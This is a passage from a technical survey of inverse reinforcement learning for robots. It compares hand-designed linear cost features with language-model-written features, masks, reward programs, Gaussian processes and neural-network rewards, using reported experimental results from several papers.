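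Whoever adds a learned feature should check it before fitting its weight. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues suggest showing the person a picture of the feature's values, or examples of the behaviour it produces, and letting them reject the feature. If the feature is meant to measure closeness to the vase, moving the vase and looking at the picture again is a useful check, because a network trained with the vase in one corner of the table may have learned to avoid that corner.

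## Using language models or neural networks in place of hand design

Feature traces and comparisons help only after someone has noticed that the cost is missing something. Two other approaches depend less on the designer's foresight. A language model can write or filter the features using general knowledge about coffee, laptops and people. A flexible function, such as a neural network, can replace the weighted sum and learn what matters from raw positions. Both can account for concerns the designer never listed, but their assumptions are harder to inspect than a list of four formulas.

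### Features written by a language model

Chen, Moorman and Gombolay (2025), in *ELEMENTAL*, keep the linear cost and have a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, write the features:

1. GPT-4o receives the simulator code that defines the state, a short description of the task and pictures of a demonstration. It writes a Python function that computes a list of features. If the code fails to run, GPT-4o receives the error message and tries again, up to three times.
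2. The features start with equal weights. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on the weighted sum, and the learner compares the policy's feature totals with the demonstrator's. It adjusts the weights to narrow the gap, trains the policy further and repeats.
3. GPT-4o receives both sets of totals and revises the features, and the process returns to step 2.

Step 2 is maximum entropy fitting, but it uses a trained policy in place of the sum over all trajectories. Because the features GPT-4o writes can differ greatly in size, Chen and colleagues rescale each weight update so that its absolute values add up to 1. This keeps every step the same size, but how the step is divided among the features still depends on the units GPT-4o chooses.

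The totals in step 3 cover only the features already on the list. In the fitting example, the demonstrator's average table total is 2.2. Suppose GPT-4o writes only a table feature. The method rescales the weights so their absolute values add up to 1, so the only weight, which penalises height, stays at 1. The policy then always takes path A, with a table total of 1, whereas an exact maximum entropy fit would match the demonstrator's 2.2. The gap between 1 and 2.2 shows that something is keeping the demonstrator away from the table, but GPT-4o has to infer from the pictures, or from general knowledge about coffee, that the reason is the laptop.

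Chen and colleagues tested the method on nine simulated robot tasks, using five demonstrations per task from policies trained with reinforcement learning, not from people. They mainly compared it with EUREKA, in which a language model writes the whole reward, including the weights, from a text description. The table gives scores for five of the tasks. Higher is better, and the scales differ between tasks.

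| Task | Inverse reinforcement learning alone | EUREKA | ELEMENTAL | ELEMENTAL with random pictures | Policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole | 28.15 | 215.91 | 233.92 | 269.46 | 260.14 |
| Fly a quadcopter | −1.87 | −0.22 | −0.30 | −1.07 | −0.27 |
| Open a cabinet | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Run on four legs | 0.88 | 6.88 | 8.49 | 7.13 | 7.00 |
| Turn an object in a robot hand | 0.01 | 11.12 | 22.97 | 20.75 | 23.70 |

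ELEMENTAL beat EUREKA on eight of the nine tasks, by 42.3% on average. That average counts one task as a 100% improvement because EUREKA never produced code that ran for it, and the median improvement is 24%. Each score is the best of three runs. EUREKA had no demonstrations, so comparing it with ELEMENTAL doesn't separate the effect of better features from the effect of the demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning alone had the same five demonstrations as ELEMENTAL and did little better than a random policy on most tasks, which is stronger evidence that the features helped.

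For the column headed "random pictures", Chen and colleagues showed GPT-4o images of random behaviour, such as a falling pole, but still fitted the weights to good demonstrations. Even so, ELEMENTAL beat EUREKA on six of the nine tasks, so much of the feature list must have come from the simulator code and GPT-4o's general knowledge. On the cabinet task, however, the score fell to zero without the right pictures.

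To check whether the language model had memorised published rewards, Chen and colleagues altered the running task by reversing the order of the state variables, reducing gravity or making the robot run backwards. EUREKA's score fell in all three versions. ELEMENTAL's fell under low gravity, hardly changed with the reversed variables and rose for running backwards. Their reported 41.3% improvement in generalisation includes the original task, and the average over the three altered versions alone is 47%.

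None of these tasks involved a personal preference, which would be harder for a language model to guess than what running looks like.

### Marking what the reward should ignore

Merker and colleagues use a language model to discard irrelevant features before the robot asks questions. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar filter to the raw state. A robot arm carries a mug, and the state consists of 19 numbers giving the gripper's position and orientation, the positions of a person and a laptop, and the height of the table. Each demonstration comes with an instruction. For "Stay away from the laptop", GPT-4o should mark only the gripper and laptop positions as relevant.

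A neural network then learns a reward r from the state and the instruction by minimising

L_demo + λ Σⱼ |r(s⁽ʲ⁾) − r(s)|

Here L_demo is low when the reward explains the demonstrations, and the sum runs over the irrelevant components and the demonstrated states. The state s⁽ʲ⁾ is s with random noise added to component j, and λ sets the penalty's weight. If moving the person by half a metre changes the reward when only the laptop should matter, the penalty is positive, and training makes the network's output less sensitive to the person's position.

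This can prevent mistakes like the one with the lamp beside the laptop, since an instruction about the laptop suggests that the lamp is irrelevant. But if the demonstrator also avoids a vase without mentioning it, the mask trains the network to ignore the vase, even though the demonstrations contain evidence that it matters.

The simulated people's preferences in the main experiment depended on five features: distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the mug's orientation. Each feature could have a weight of −1, 0 or 1, which gives 242 preferences after excluding the one where all weights are zero. The baseline was the same network trained with the same demonstrations and instructions but no mask, and it needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match the masked network's performance. Simply setting the irrelevant components to zero worked well with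 perfect masks but poorly with GPT-4o's, probably because the network could never recover a component that GPT-4o had wrongly removed.

When the instruction was clear, GPT-4o marked every relevant component, and 79% of the components it marked were relevant. For vague instructions such as "Stay away", Hwang and colleagues had GPT-5 compare the demonstration with the shortest path and complete the sentence, which it did correctly 76.4% of the time. Using the completed instructions raised the share of marked components that were relevant from 53% to 71%, but lowered the share of relevant components that GPT-4o found from 91% to 88%. Missing a relevant component is usually the worse error, because training then penalises the network for responding to something the person asked for.

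Two experts also gave 1,200 demonstrations on a real robot arm, covering 50 preferences. The learned reward was then used to choose among recorded trajectories. Choices made using GPT-4o's masks lost 44.8% less true reward than those made using the unmasked network, and choices made using perfect masks lost 59.4% less.

In simulation, the true reward was always a weighted sum of five features that a designer could have written by hand, and no competing method received those features. The experiments therefore show that masks reduce the data a neural network needs, but they do not test whether a masked network needs less data than a linear cost over those five features.

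### Rewards as programs

A language model can also write the entire reward as a program. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, start with expert and random trajectories, and have a language model write several Python functions meant to give expert states higher rewards. An evolutionary search then improves them. In each round, the language model receives a program and some states that it scored badly, and writes a revised version. The search keeps the programs with the highest fitness:

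fitness = average of log D over expert states + average of log(1 − D) over other states

where

D = exp(r) / (exp(r) + π(a|s))

Here r is the program's reward and π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy takes the observed action. D estimates the probability that a state came from the expert. If π is 0.5, a reward of 2 gives D = 0.94 and a reward of −2 gives D = 0.21. In some experiments, an agent also trains on the best program, and its trajectories become new non-expert examples.

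A program can express "tilted and over the laptop" in one line, so a designer doesn't have to list every product of two features. It can also represent threshold or priority rules that a weighted sum can't, and a person can read and edit the program.

The main baseline in the maze tasks was GAIL, which trains a neural network to tell expert behaviour from the learner's and uses its output as a reward. The table shows how often the trained agents succeeded.

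| Maze task | GAIL, 2,000 demonstrations per task | GRACE, 8 demonstrations per task | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 35% | 100% | 100% |
| Open two doors | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| Open the matching door (a new task) | 20% | 35% | 79% |
| One reward for many tasks | 31% | 92% | 95% |

GRACE used far fewer demonstrations than GAIL, but its programs read a grid that labels each object's type and colour, while GAIL's network had to learn from images. On the new task, which could not have appeared in public code used to train the language model, GRACE did less than half as well as the true reward.

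In simulated walking tasks, both methods worked from numerical states. GRACE did better than GAIL on three of the four robots, even when GAIL had 200 demonstrations. But on the humanoid, which has the most complex body, GAIL scored 6,521 and GRACE scored at most 5,921. Sapora and colleagues suggest that language models reason poorly about long lists of numbers. Each GRACE reward for these tasks also took about 2,000 calls to a language model.

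In the mazes, only the last state of each expert run counted as an expert state. This makes sense when the task is to open a door, but it would be useless for the cup task, where all the paths end in the same place and the demonstrator's concern for the laptop affects only the route.

### Learning a curve over known features

Even if a designer keeps the features, the cost doesn't have to be a weighted sum. The Gaussian process method of Levine and colleagues, which outperformed linear methods in the driving and coloured-object experiments, assumes that states with similar relevant features have similar rewards. For two states with feature values x and x′, the assumed covariance between their rewards is

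k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−½ Σₖ λₖ (xₖ − x′ₖ)²)

where σ² sets how much rewards vary overall and λₖ is the relevance of feature k. The learner fits the relevances along with rewards at a set of reference states, balancing the probability of the demonstrations against the simplicity of the function.

Suppose λ is 25 for the distance to the laptop in metres and 0 for the distance to the lamp. The lamp then has no effect, and the correlation between rewards is 0.88 at 0.2 and 0.3 metres from the laptop but practically zero at 0.2 and 1.2 metres. So if the demonstrations stay within half a metre of the laptop, the predicted reward at 1.2 metres returns to the assumed average of zero. A linear cost would keep rewarding every extra metre, and the demonstrations can't establish which prediction is right.

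In the coloured-object grid, the method performed well with up to 12 colours, although only two of them mattered. Levine and colleagues show in a poster that, in a driving task with human demonstrations, it correctly penalised speeding near police, while the competing methods did not. All the methods had the same information about the environment, so the results are good evidence for using nonlinear rewards when the true reward is nonlinear. But the method becomes slow on large problems, because doubling the number of reference states makes one of the main calculations take about eight times as long.

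### Networks that learn from raw states

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the Gaussian process with a neural network, whose prediction time doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations. Let c_θ(s) be the cost that the network assigns to state s. Maximum entropy training then follows

gradient of L = Σₛ (V_θ(s) − V_dem(s)) ∂c_θ(s)/∂θ

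where V_θ(s) is how often the model expects to visit the state and V_dem(s) is how often the demonstrator visits it. For a linear cost, ∂c_θ(s)/∂θ is just φ(s), so the formula reduces to the difference in feature totals used earlier. For a network, ordinary backpropagation computes this derivative.

If the model's predicted paths cross over the laptop on 40% of runs and the demonstrator's do so on 10%, training raises the cost of that position. It also changes the cost of other positions, because they share the same parameters. Wulfmeier and colleagues use convolutional layers, which combine neighbouring cells of a map, so the network can learn that cells near an obstacle are costly without receiving a distance feature. This works only if the state is a regular grid, so it is hard to apply to an arm with seven joints. In their tests, the network matched the best existing methods on one benchmark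 and beat them on another with a more complex reward.

In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) train reward networks for robot arms without predefined features. They generate smooth random variations of each demonstration and train the networks to give the demonstration a higher total reward, using the same formula as for pairs of states in a feature trace. They also train the networks to score a correction above the movement it replaced, and a preferred trajectory above the rejected one. The robot averages the outputs of three networks and can ask about pairs of trajectories on which they disagree. This method combines all three kinds of feedback in one model, but it assumes that every variation is worse than the demonstration. Someone who doesn't care whether the cup passes 0.5 or 0.6 metres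 from the laptop still has to demonstrate one distance, and the networks then learn to give that distance a higher reward.

### Many functions fit the same data

Flexible functions make the ambiguity in demonstrations worse. Suppose every demonstration keeps the cup either 0.2 or 0.4 metres from the laptop, and the data imply that a step at 0.2 metres costs one unit more. These functions of the distance d all fit:

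| Cost of one step | At 0.2 m | At 0.4 m | At 0.8 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 − 5d | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.4/d | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 inside 0.3 m, 1 outside | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the robot can move from 0.4 to 0.8 metres by accepting one unit of extra cost for height. Only the first function makes the move worthwhile. A designer who includes distance as a linear feature has chosen that function in advance. A neural network can represent all three, so which one it learns depends on its architecture, starting parameters and the penalties used in training.

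A network's architecture can also limit how much a single state matters. Mehta and Losey's networks keep the reward of each state between −1 and 1. One step with the cup on the keyboard can therefore be at most 2 units worse than any other step, and a robot might accept it to make a few other steps slightly better. But the limit also prevents the runaway rewards that joint speed could produce in a linear cost.

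The inputs still limit what the cost function can depend on. The 19 input numbers in *Masked IRL*, for example, don't describe a vase. Camera images would show it, but training on images from scratch takes a lot of data, so researchers usually start with a network already trained on other images. In *What Matters to You?*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023) took a network trained to classify photographs and adjusted only its last layer, which produces 32 numbers. These are weighted sums of whatever the earlier layers detect, so the classification data largely determines which features are available, a choice the designer would otherwise make.

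Tian and colleagues adjusted the last layer using a simulated person's 150 rankings of three videos each, then rewarded the robot for resembling ten expert demonstrations on the 32 numbers. In a task where the robot had to push an object around a forbidden zone, this learned reward worked as well as the true reward. A network trained to predict the reward directly from the same rankings gave high scores to behaviour the simulated person disliked. However, that network didn't have the ten demonstrations, so part of the difference may come from the extra data.

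A language model's training data also determines which concerns it rates as likely. GPT-4o will probably suggest keeping coffee away from a laptop, because many people have written about that. An owner with unusual preferences has to state them, and the designer can't easily find out which preferences the model rated as implausible.

### Does hand design still help?

After reviewing more than 100 papers in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024) argued against hand-designed features because nobody can list everything people might care about. Mehta and Losey simulated 500 people who cared about three features and gave a linear learner only two of them. The learner's behaviour got worse as the simulated people answered more questions. A neural network given none of the features eventually did better.

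The case for features is that a learner without them can need thousands of demonstrations per task and still rely on accidental cues, as Bobu and colleagues point out. Learning from many related tasks reduces the data needed for each new one, but they note that designers then "trade hand-crafting features for hand-crafting task distributions", because someone has to choose tasks that represent what users will want.

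One paper proposes scoring a robot's features by how closely a linear transformation of them can reproduce the features a person uses, minus a penalty for the number of features. A short list scores well only if it is complete. A raw state can score badly even if it contains a laptop's position, because no linear transformation turns joint angles into distance from the laptop. In earlier work that the paper cites, learning from features taught by people produced about a third of the error of learning from the raw state, but the advantage disappeared when the taught features were noisy.

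Mehta and Losey made the closest comparison between a linear cost and a network. Simulated people gave 20 demonstrations and corrections in each of three tasks: staying near a table, avoiding a laptop and keeping a cup upright. One competing method updated the weights on a fixed list of features, and the other could also learn missing features from traces. The networks received the same listed features and the raw state.

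When the list was complete, the networks did about as well as both competitors on the table task, worse than one of them on the laptop task, and worse than both on the cup task. When one feature was missing, the networks did better than both on the laptop and cup tasks. On the table task, they did better than the learner that used traces but did not differ significantly from the fixed list (p = 0.074).

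The result for traces conflicts with the finding by Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues that teaching the missing feature worked better than learning the whole reward with a network. In both studies, the researchers' own method performed better. Mehta and Losey's simulated people gave ten traces for each missing feature on top of the 20 other inputs, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the conflict. The quality of the traces and the way each network learned could both matter, but nobody has tested the two methods under the same conditions.

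The main comparisons differ in how much they reveal about the choice of features:

| Comparison | What both sides had | What differed | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta and Losey, complete list | Features and 20 inputs | Linear cost or network with the raw state | Linear cost, or no clear difference |
| Mehta and Losey, one feature missing | Remaining feature and 20 inputs | Linear cost or network with the raw state | Network, in most tests |
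| Levine and colleagues | Features and demonstrations | Linear or nonlinear reward | Nonlinear, when the true reward was nonlinear |
| Hwang and colleagues | Network, demonstrations and instructions | Mask from a language model | Network with the mask |
| Chen and colleagues, against EUREKA | Language model and tasks | Demonstrations, pictures and who sets the weights | ELEMENTAL, on eight of nine tasks |
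| Sapora and colleagues, mazes | Training method for the agent | Number of demonstrations and form of the input | GRACE, or no difference |

The first four rows compare methods that differ in nearly nothing but the cost function. They suggest that a linear cost is hard to beat when the feature list is complete and the true cost is linear in those features, and that flexible functions help most when either condition fails. The last two rows compare whole systems, so we can't tell from them how much of the difference comes from giving up hand-designed features.

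Some researchers still choose a short list of features even when they could use a large network. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) learns a reward for language models from examples of good responses, using only a few named features of a response and their interactions. The reward improved the base model, and improved it further after ordinary training on the examples. Because the features have names, a practitioner can check which ones raise the reward before training a model on it.

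A designer can also keep the weighted sum for known concerns and add a network for the rest, as Katz and colleagues did with their fifth driving feature. The network can then respond to the vase if the vase's position is in the input. A penalty on the size of the network's contribution would make the learner use the named features wherever they explain the behaviour. Where the contribution remained large, the designer could look for a missing feature.
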